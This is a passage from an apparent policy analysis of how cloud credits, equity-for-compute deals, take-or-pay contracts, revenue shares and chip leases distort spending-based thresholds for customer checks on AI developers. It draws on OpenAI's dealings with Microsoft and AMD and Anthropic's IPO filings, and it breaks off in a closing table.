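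Some investors supply computing to startups in which they hold shares. In 2023 the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up Andromeda, a cluster of 2,512 H100s for startups they had invested in. The Information reported in 2024 that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was renting GPUs to startups in exchange for equity through a programme called Oxygen, which it planned to expand to more than 20,000 chips. In September 2025 CoreWeave launched a venture arm that invests cash in startups and also offers them computing in exchange for equity.

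These clusters are far larger than anything a startup could rent with credits. Running continuously, 2,512 H100s provide 5.4 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, about 37 times what AWS's $1 million grant buys. A cluster of 20,000 would provide 43 million, slightly more than the 39 million implied by Heim and Koessler's cost estimate for a run of 10^26 operations. An investor would normally divide such a cluster among many companies, but a single startup could receive a large share for a few months.

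If a startup pays for GPU time entirely in shares, its cash bill for that time is zero. If it pays a reduced rate and makes up the rest in shares, the bill understates its computing as a discount would, but no price list will show the size of the discount. If an investor instead puts in cash and the startup spends it on computing at the ordinary rate, spend measures the startup's computing as accurately as it does any other customer's, even if all the money came from the cloud provider.

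The dollar value of shares given for GPU time doesn't reliably measure how much compute a startup received. Suppose a startup gives up 5% of its equity for 1 million chip-hours. It has paid $2 per chip-hour if investors value the company at $40 million, and $10 if they value it at $200 million. The amount of compute is the same in both cases, and the difference in price comes from what investors think of the startup's prospects.

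### When a fund holds the contract

In deals through its venture arm, CoreWeave supplies the chips and deals directly with the startup, so it knows who the customer is and can count the chip-hours whatever it received in return. When a venture fund rents a cluster from a cloud provider and lets its startups use it, the provider contracts with the fund and invoices the fund, and may not know which startup is using which machines.

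Suppose a fund called Cedar rents 5,000 H100s for a 90-day quarter at $3 per chip-hour. It receives 10.8 million chip-hours and a bill for $32.4 million. Aster and Birch's regulator would give Cedar a full check under either the $30 million threshold or the intended threshold of 10 million chip-hours. If Cedar divides the cluster equally among 20 startups, each gets 540,000 chip-hours, far below the intended threshold. If Cedar lends the whole cluster to one startup, that startup should get a full check, but its own bill may be zero.

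Cedar's bill and its total chip-hours are the same in both cases, so measuring chip-hours instead of spending does not help. The provider measures the right amount of computing but attributes it to Cedar, an investor that trains no models. To identify the startup, the provider needs to know how Cedar divided the machines. Cedar knows this because it decides who gets access and when.

A size rule could therefore treat the fund as the customer for payment and the startup as the customer for checks. Cedar would report each startup's chip-hours to the provider or carry out the checks itself. Each startup's use would also have to be added to anything it rents elsewhere. Otherwise, a startup could stay below the boundary by getting half its computing from Cedar and half through its own cloud account.

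### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US government has drafted a rule that covers free computing and middlemen. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers identify their customers and verify the identities of foreign ones, mainly to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously.

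The proposal took its definition of a cloud infrastructure product from an executive order of January 2021. It covers any service that gives a customer processing, storage or networks on which to run its own software, "including complimentary or 'trial' offerings". A startup paying only with free credits would therefore count as a customer from the day it opened its account. A provider could apply to exempt a particular type of account, but it would have to show that it followed good security practices to prevent abuse.

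The identity rules had no minimum in dollars or chip-hours. A provider would have to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, internet addresses, and means and source of payment, and identify the customer's beneficial owners. For a startup on credits, the source of payment would be the provider, and for one of Cedar's startups it might be the fund. A careful provider could use the payment record to spot computing that someone else had paid for.

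Providers would have a separate duty to report to the government when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would set the technical conditions for such a model, and suggested they might include the amount of computing used in training. Free use could trigger a report just as paid use could, because the test depended on the model being trained.

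Under the proposal, an American reseller would count as a provider and have to run its own identity checks, though it could adopt those of the cloud company that supplied it. An American provider would also have to make sure its foreign resellers checked their customers. The proposal defined a foreign reseller as anyone abroad who opened an account to provide the service, "in whole or in part", to a third party. A fund like Cedar looks like a reseller under that wording even if it takes only shares, since the definition does not require a cash price.

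The fund would then know who its startups were, but the proposal's rules would not have distinguished them by size. A provider would have had to collect American startups' details but not verify them, a lighter requirement than for foreign startups. A scheme like Egan and Heim's would still need a figure for how much computing each startup used.

The department does not appear to have put the proposal into force. The latest step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service IaaS providers* is the close of consultation on 29 April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty and the rules for foreign resellers, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but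 not enacted, based on a copy of the document from March 2025.

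## Microsoft's credits to OpenAI

OpenAI also started out on an investor's cloud credits, but it used them to train some of the largest AI models of the time. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to develop its products exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI barely generated any revenue for Azure, according to internal data viewed by The Information, even though Azure appeared to have won a big customer from Amazon and Google. The deal included a lot of Azure credits, so OpenAI could rent the servers on which it trained its models almost for free.

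OpenAI used Azure heavily. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's exclusive use. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites Microsoft's description of the machine as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Running continuously for a 90-day quarter, it would have supplied 21.6 million chip-hours. That is more than twice the 10 million at which Aster and Birch's regulator wanted full checks, although GPUs in 2020 were much slower than an H100.

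A due diligence tier based on Azure's revenue would therefore have put OpenAI among the small customers, even though it had exclusive use of one of the world's largest computers. This is the clearest known example of how such a tier could miss a frontier developer. OpenAI's deal was also much larger than the startup grants. If only a tenth of the $1 billion had come as credits, they would have been worth $100 million, more than three times the $30 million threshold in the Aster and Birch example.

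Microsoft could hardly have overlooked OpenAI, since it had built the machine OpenAI used. But a rule that told providers to sort customers by revenue could have missed OpenAI, as could a regulator who asked only for a list of the customers who brought in the most revenue.

### The later rounds

Press reports put Microsoft's next large investment, announced in January 2023, at $10 billion. That November, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money. The funding came in tranches, and a significant portion took the form of cloud computing purchases instead of cash. Dividing $10 billion by the price of a chip-hour in 2023 would have counted computing that Microsoft had not yet supplied.

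Microsoft reports in its annual filing for the year to June 2026 that it has committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI and has funded $11.9 billion of that. It holds a stake of about 25%. The FTC's staff, drawing on press reports, gave a total of $13.75 billion, including $750 million from a funding round in October 2024. Microsoft does not separate cash from credits in describing the investment, so the public evidence on the split is still only that credits made up "a lot" of the 2019 investment and "a significant portion" of the 2023 one.

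### One chip-hour paid for with credit

Suppose that Microsoft charges OpenAI $3 to use one chip for an hour, and that OpenAI pays with credit from Microsoft's investment. That hour appears differently in each set of records.

Microsoft commits money to OpenAI in return for a stake, according to its filings. The Information and Albergotti report that part of this commitment then becomes a balance of Azure credit. When OpenAI uses the chip for an hour, Azure presumably records the hour and takes $3 off the balance. This is an inference from how Microsoft meters startup credits.

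How much revenue Microsoft then records is uncertain. Under the accounting policy in its 2026 filing, Microsoft records revenue from metered cloud services as customers use them, in the amount it expects to receive. It treats credits as "variable consideration", a part of the price that can change and that it has to estimate. If Microsoft regards OpenAI's credit as a price reduction, it expects to receive nothing for the hour and records no revenue. But Microsoft also received a stake in OpenAI for its investment, and if it regards the credit as already paid for with that stake, it could record the full $3.

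The Information's finding is consistent with a price reduction for the 2019 credits. In its account of the OpenAI investment, Microsoft does not explain how it treated the credits in later rounds.

| Record | What it shows for the hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's usage meter | 1 chip-hour | Inferred from Microsoft's terms for startup credits |
| Credit balance | Falls by $3 | Inferred from the same terms |
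| OpenAI's cash payments | $0 | Follows from paying with credit |
| Microsoft's revenue | $0 or $3 | The Information's finding points to $0 in the early years |
| OpenAI's expenses | Probably $3 | Inferred from ordinary accounting, which records a cost when a company uses a service |

Metered usage is the only measure that doesn't depend on accounting decisions. If a regulator had to use dollars, OpenAI's expenses would be a better measure than Microsoft's revenue, but a cloud provider doesn't normally see its customers' accounts.

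### The leaked Azure figures

In November 2025 the newsletter writer Ed Zitron published *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, which gives figures from documents he had seen. OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on Azure inference (running trained models to answer users) in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Quarterly spending rose from $547 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

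Zitron had no figures for training. The leak also left out what OpenAI paid other cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Google. According to Briefly's *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft*, the Financial Times saw the documents too. A Microsoft spokesperson told the newspaper that the numbers "aren't quite right" but would not elaborate. A person familiar with OpenAI suggested to the newspaper that the figures did not fully cover the two companies' dealings.

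A source told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI's spending on training was mostly non-cash because OpenAI used credits that Microsoft had awarded as part of its investment, according to the version of the article in AI News' *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash, according to a summary of the same report in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. This account rests on one anonymous source, but it is consistent with what The Information and Albergotti had found earlier.

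If the source is right, OpenAI's cash payments would have mainly reflected how many people were using ChatGPT and excluded most of its training compute.

In June 2026, Zitron published better evidence on the total in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which reported figures from OpenAI's audited accounts that the Financial Times independently verified. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 came to $17.2 billion. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron believes is mostly the cost of training, and $6.05 billion was "cost of revenue", the cost of providing OpenAI's products.

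These figures put rough limits on how much a cash measure could have understated OpenAI's Azure use in 2025. If OpenAI had paid for all the research and development with credits, its cash bill would have been $6.6 billion, and its Azure use would have been 2.6 times that. If credits had covered only half, the factor would have been 1.4. Even the lower cash figure is more than 200 times a $30 million threshold. Credits could have kept OpenAI out of the top tier in its early years, but no longer by 2025.

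The credits were also too small to pay for most of OpenAI's training for long. Microsoft funded $11.9 billion between 2019 and June 2026, some of it in cash. OpenAI's research and development bill from Microsoft was almost as large in 2025 alone. The $1.1 billion Microsoft had yet to provide would have covered about 17 days of OpenAI's business with Microsoft at the average rate for the year to June 2026, although OpenAI may also have had unspent credits from earlier tranches.

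The leak and the audited accounts are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI spent as much on inference in the fourth quarter of 2025 as in the third, the leaked figures imply at least $12.3 billion for the year, about twice the cost of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft. OpenAI may have booked some inference under research, such as running models to test them or generate training data. The leaked documents may also have valued the computing at different prices than the accounts did. An outsider therefore can't tell from the dollar figures how much of OpenAI's computing went into training and how much into serving users. The total of $17.2 billion is more useful for a size threshold because it doesn't depend on how OpenAI classified each cost.

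| Figure | Period | Amount | Includes training? | Includes revenue share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked inference spending on Azure | 2024 | $3.77 billion | No | No |
| Leaked inference spending on Azure | January to September 2025 | $8.67 billion | No | No |
| OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft | 2025 | $17.2 billion | Probably | Unclear |
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI | July 2025 to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | Yes, except any use that Microsoft treated as free | Yes |

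The revenue share in the last column is a cut of OpenAI's sales that it pays to Microsoft, and it buys no computing.

### OpenAI's discount

Even with a complete dollar figure, calculating chip-hours requires the rate OpenAI pays, which is not public. In July 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft was charging OpenAI a heavily discounted price of about $1.30 an hour for each A100.

At that price, the leaked $3.77 billion for inference in 2024 would have paid for 2.9 billion chip-hours, or about 330,000 A100s running all year. An analyst who assumed $3 an hour would have estimated about 143,000, which is too low by a factor of 2.3 because of the price alone. Neither number is a count of real machines, because OpenAI also used newer chips and part of the bill may have been for storage and networking.

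The same correction works for any discount:

chip-hours = bill ÷ (list price × (1 − discount))

At a 50% discount, the same bill covers twice as many chip-hours as at list price, and at a 75% discount it covers four times as many. An error in the assumed discount matters more when the discount is deeper. If an analyst assumes 70% and the true figure is 80%, the estimate of chip-hours is a third too low.

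FTC staff examined confidential documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic and found that cloud providers gave their AI partners some discounts "significantly larger" than certain advertised ones. As an example of an advertised discount, the staff cited Google's reduction of about 56% for a three-year commitment on some GPU machines. The study doesn't give the private rates or show which partner received them. The staff also could not tell whether other large customers had negotiated equally good terms, because they had not asked about those customers.

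In a blog post on the study, the FTC quoted an employee of one provider who complained that a few large customers with "steep discounts" were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. The employee thought the discounts were leading customers to hoard chips. If so, the customers who hold the most capacity may pay the least per chip-hour, and some of that capacity may be idle. Spending would then understate how much compute those customers could use for a large training run at short notice.

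### Investments that come back as cloud spending

The FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In each, the developer had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". According to public reports, OpenAI committed to spend "billions" with Microsoft, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google.

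One provider publicly claimed that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams. The staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw such investments and commitments as linked. The first strategic reason one provider listed for its partnership was the chance to secure a large cloud commitment. Another document described the risk as limited, because if the developer ran out of money, the provider could resell the capacity or use it itself.

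Required spending and credits are close substitutes for the companies, but they produce very different bills. Suppose a provider gives one developer $1 billion in credits and another $1 billion in cash that must be spent on the provider's cloud. At $3 per chip-hour, each gets about 333 million chip-hours. The provider bills the developer with cash $1 billion and records that amount as revenue. The developer with credits pays nothing, and the provider may record no revenue from it. Tiers based on revenue would therefore place the developer with cash among the largest customers and the developer with credits among the smallest.

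The provider can prevent this by valuing credit-funded use at the price it charges when customers pay cash. Circular spending needs no such correction. Critics worry that circular deals inflate a provider's sales or tie a developer to one cloud, which are reasonable concerns for investors and competition regulators but don't make the bill a worse measure of computing.

The FTC staff found that these partnerships also gave providers confidential financial data from their partners, and that one provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A provider with this much access would know that its partner was a frontier developer well before the partner crossed any threshold. The provider's stake in its partner is therefore a bigger obstacle to proper checks than any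 lack of information.

The FTC staff left open how credits affect the market. In its blog post, the FTC listed cloud credits and committed spending among the contract features it wanted to explore in future.

### The terms in 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. The newsletter Deep Quarry reported that OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend $250 billion, so the commitment depends on rapid growth.

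Microsoft recorded very little revenue from OpenAI in its early years as a customer, but OpenAI is now Microsoft's most important source of AI income. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, citing Bloomberg, describes the $24.1 billion from OpenAI as most of Microsoft's AI business. Microsoft disclosed the figure because it owns enough of OpenAI for US accounting rules to treat the two as related parties. The public would not normally learn how much a single customer had paid.

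The revenue figure now has an error in the opposite direction, because it includes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. These payments rise when ChatGPT gains subscribers, even if OpenAI uses no more computing. OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which would be $2.6 billion on its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. Zitron's leaked documents show smaller payments, $866 million in the first nine months of 2025, apparently because Microsoft returns part of its own income from selling OpenAI's models.

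The companies' 2026 terms now cap the revenue share, which runs through 2030, at $38 billion, according to Particle.news' *OpenAIMicrosoft Deal Caps Revenue Share at $38 Billion, Shifts to Non-Exclusive Licensing*. Muppidi and Holmes's *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* reports that the payments could have reached $135 billion without the new deal. Even with the cap, counting these payments as compute spending could cause a large error. Microsoft can easily separate them out because it knows which payments are for Azure.

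OpenAI's payments also lag its use of compute. It owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate. Microsoft says its customers generally have to pay within 30 to 60 days. OpenAI's use was probably growing, so the delay may be shorter than three months, but a regulator who counted only money received would still be measuring earlier use.

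OpenAI's $250 billion commitment shows years ahead that the company belongs in the top tier, but it is a poor estimate of how much compute OpenAI will use. The money would buy 125 billion chip-hours at $2 each, but only 50 billion at $5. The chips OpenAI will rent towards the end of the contract may not exist yet.

Azure's records also cover a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing, so even a perfect count of Azure chip-hours would now miss much of it. According to Holmes and Efrati, Microsoft received nearly all of OpenAI's spending on servers for about three years, before OpenAI signed very large deals with Microsoft's rivals. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of them for computing, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. If that total includes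 the whole Azure commitment, Microsoft's share is about 38%.

### When a chip supplier gives its customer shares

Microsoft received a stake in OpenAI, its computing customer, whereas AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, offered OpenAI a stake in AMD. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to the shares in stages as its purchases grow and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the full warrant would be worth about $96 billion.

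Because OpenAI has to buy chips to earn the shares, the warrant acts as a rebate on the price. Suppose a developer called Dogwood buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and receives shares in the supplier worth $600 million. The invoices total $3 billion, but the net cost is $2.4 billion, or $24,000 per chip. If the shares then double in value, the net cost falls to $1.8 billion. A regulator who deducted the value of the shares from Dogwood's spending would conclude that Dogwood's compute had shrunk by a quarter, even though it still had the same 100,000 chips.

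Using the invoices avoids that problem but can overstate Dogwood's compute. A rival that bought the same number of chips at $24,000 each and received no shares would have a bill $600 million lower. The supplier's reported revenue may be closer to the net cost, because US accounting rules generally require a company to deduct from revenue the value of shares it gives to a customer, measured when it grants them.

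AMD sells chips and does not rent them out by the hour. If OpenAI uses AMD's chips in a cloud company's data centre, that company's bill won't show the rebate OpenAI gets directly from AMD through the warrant. The cloud company can still count the chip-hours without knowing about the warrant.

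## Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also rents computing from companies that have invested in it. Its bills can overstate how much computing it uses, because its contracts require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the computing. OpenAI's early bills greatly understated its use because Microsoft gave it credits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, made the contract terms public on 26 October 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, gives newer figures.

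### The minimum payments

The minimums in the amended filing total $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Sean calculated the yearly averages below by assuming equal payments throughout each contract.

| Supplier | Contract period | Minimum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
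| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion |

The three contracts are take-or-pay commitments, meaning Anthropic must pay a minimum sum "regardless of actual usage" (prospectus, quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If its spending with Google or Amazon falls below the minimum, Anthropic pays the difference, known as a true-up, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

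Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract for which Microsoft fails to provide the capacity. Sean notes that in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Such a delay reduces the bill and the computing together, so it doesn't distort current spending as a measure of compute, but it makes the total commitment a worse forecast.

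The totals also change. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Microsoft's was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025 (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*) and has since risen by half.

A report published before the prospectus put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. That is $40 billion a year, or 2.4 times the average minimum in the amended filing. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures covered the same agreements.

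### Four sums for one customer

A rule that sorts customers by spend could measure spend as the total commitment, the annual minimum, the amount invoiced or the value of the capacity used. Suppose a customer, Elm, signs a ten-year contract with a minimum of $1 billion a year and a price of $2 per chip-hour, and uses 300 million chip-hours in the first year.

| Sum | Elm's first year | Chip-hours at $2 each |
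|---|---|---|
| Total commitment | $10 billion | 5 billion |
| Annual minimum | $1 billion | 500 million |
| Amount invoiced | $1 billion, including a true-up of $400 million | 500 million |
| Value of capacity used | $600 million | 300 million |

The invoice overstates Elm's use by two-thirds. The other 200 million chip-hours, like the unused commitments at Google and AWS, count as supplied only if the provider kept the chips ready for Elm. The provider knows whether it did, and can correct the error by leaving out the part of the true-up that paid for chips Elm never had.

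A fast-growing customer may never owe a true-up. If Elm used 800 million chip-hours, its invoice would be $1.6 billion, equal to the value of the capacity it used. The annual minimum would understate its computing by more than a third.

Anthropic's filings give the total commitments but not what each supplier invoiced or how much of the capacity Anthropic used. The company also redacted large parts of the contracts it published, including the price of each pod of chips and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). As with OpenAI, an outsider therefore can't convert a bill into chip-hours.

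### Commitments and current spending

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Zinner reports that they were about twice its revenue a year earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that first-half revenue grew by 1,300%. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $1.2 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

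| Period | Compute cost, all suppliers | The same at a yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | About $9.0 billion | $18 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $39 billion |

The three minimums total about 31 times what Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers in the first half of 2026, and about 120 times what it spent in the first half of 2025. A regulator who treated the total commitment as current use would overstate that use by more than any discount could explain.

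Dividing the total by the length of the contract gives a much better estimate, but it can still be too high in the early years. In the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's computing came under short-term commitments. If that sum is part of the $9.9 billion in the table, multi-year contracts with all suppliers cost at most $4.9 billion that quarter, less than the $6.9 billion quarterly average of Google's and Amazon's minimums alone. Anthropic was probably spending less than the average because the suppliers had not yet delivered all the capacity.

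EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment, of 10 November, shows $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, Anthropic's committed payments will rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030.

The third-quarter bill also overstates how fast Anthropic's computing grew. The company says its short-term computing costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo. If it costs twice as much, which is plausible given that AWS's list price for an H100 is 2.3 times its three-year rate, the $5.0 billion of short-term computing would have cost $2.5 billion on long contracts. Computing costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, but if all second-quarter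 computing was on long contracts, the amount of computing would have grown by only about 31%.

### Which commitments to count

Journalists and analysts who read the same October prospectus reached very different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn puts the total as high as $750 billion once chip leases are included, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion. The first amendment to the filing then gave $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September.

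Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, deployment and price. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI by 2029, but either company can cancel those deals on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

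Anthropic's bill from SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. SpaceXAI could therefore bill Anthropic more than any other supplier does, even though Anthropic's firm commitment to it is among its smallest. Counting only committed spending would badly understate the computing Anthropic gets from SpaceXAI.

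### Money from the suppliers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares and offered up to $20 billion more until December 2030, according to Zinner. Anthropic can draw on that money if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts with other companies. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more, which it releases in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

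Google's $10.0 billion would cover about seven months of its average minimum, and Amazon's $5.0 billion would cover between five and six months. But Anthropic doesn't currently need its suppliers' money to pay their bills. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that November's share sale raised another $81.3 billion, a record.

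These investments are in cash, so they don't lower Anthropic's bill the way Azure credits lowered OpenAI's. However, older loans can change the net payments between Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of these interest-free loans to Anthropic and, when they fall due, can recover them by withholding some of the money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

Suppose in one quarter Anthropic owes Amazon $3 billion for computing, and Amazon owes Anthropic $2 billion. Normally Amazon would receive a net $1 billion. If it withholds the $2 billion to recover part of the loan, it receives $3 billion, although Anthropic has used the same number of chips. A provider should therefore measure a customer's compute from the computing invoice before deducting anything it owes the customer.

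A regulator would learn little about these ties from an ownership check. The contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Both caps are well below the 25% stake at which Egan and Heim would have a provider identify an owner. The founders have much more control, because a company they own holds a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would identify the founders but might not record its own investment.

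Even so, the equity stakes are valuable enough to weaken a provider's interest in a strict check. In June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion and expected the sale of shares to bring large gains to early investors, especially Amazon and Google. Anthropic itself warns investors of potential conflicts of interest over a loan from the chip company Broadcom, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

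### When the chip supplier gets paid

Broadcom's loan separates payment from computing more than any of the cloud contracts do. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Anthropic can use the loan only for the rent, because the agreement rules out paying any of it to Anthropic in cash.

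The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" as defined in the agreement. Each quarter Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. If the normal rate is 2.25% a quarter, $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of $1.09 billion after one year and $1.43 billion after four.

Broadcom receives no cash for rent covered by the notes while the chips run, so a regulator who counted cash receipts would see no computing during the lease. Years later, the regulator would see a large payment for chips that might already be out of use, and part of it would be interest, which buys no chip-hours. The rent charged each quarter is a better measure, and a count of the leased chips is better still.

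A second arrangement has the opposite timing. In October 2026, four financial companies announced a new company with $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom's accelerators and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom can collect the purchase price around the time of delivery, while Anthropic pays rent to the new company over the life of the lease.

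| Arrangement | Cash the supplier receives while the chips run |
|---|---|
| Cloud contracts with Google and Amazon | Charges for use, and a true-up if Anthropic spends too little |
| Cloud contract with Microsoft | Payments for the capacity Microsoft has delivered |
| Broadcom lease with rent paid in notes | None until Anthropic repays the notes |
| Chips bought by the new company | Rent goes to the new company, and Broadcom has probably already had its money |

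Leases also raise the question of who should check customers. Anthropic is building up a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and manage the data centres while Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over a five-year lease, excluding interest. Egan and Heim would require cloud providers to check their customers, but in these deals one company may own the chips and another may run the building, and it isn't obvious that either is a cloud provider. A measure of cloud spending could miss the leased computing completely.

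### From the bill to the size of a model

Even an accurate measure of a customer's total computing is a poor guide to the size of any one model. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Anthropic's $9.0 billion for the first half of 2026 would buy 3 billion H100-hours. Heim and his co-authors give two estimates for a training run of 10^26 operations, 39 million and 130 million H100-hours, so 3 billion would be enough for between 23 and 77 such runs.

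An analyst might guess that training a flagship model takes a fifth of that computing, or between 4.6 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is below that range. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

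According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified on social media that the figure includes the training a model receives after its first, general stage. The figure doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement doesn't rule out that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26 operations.

At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $117 million and $390 million, or about 1% to 4% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that $2.4 billion of the bill went on answering customers' requests. The remaining $6.6 billion would have paid for at least 17 such runs. Kahn also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes other research costs.

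Research and experiments, Anthropic's own use of its models, and idle capacity probably account for much of the gap. Timing also matters, because Anthropic may have trained some of its 2026 models in 2025, when its bills were far smaller and the same run would have been a larger share of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing between uses. A cloud provider usually can't see enough of a customer's work to report this itself.

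Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider the size of each training run, what models can do, and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Since June, Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers.

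When a cloud provider checks its customers, a customer's total compute is more useful than the size of any one model. A provider that added up all of Anthropic's compute could hardly have missed the company, but one that looked only for training runs above 10^26 operations could have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Why the errors matter little for Anthropic

Aster and Birch's regulator set its threshold at $30 million a quarter. All the available figures for Anthropic are far above that.

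| Figure | Amount | Multiple of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total commitment to the three clouds | $276.2 billion | 9,200 |
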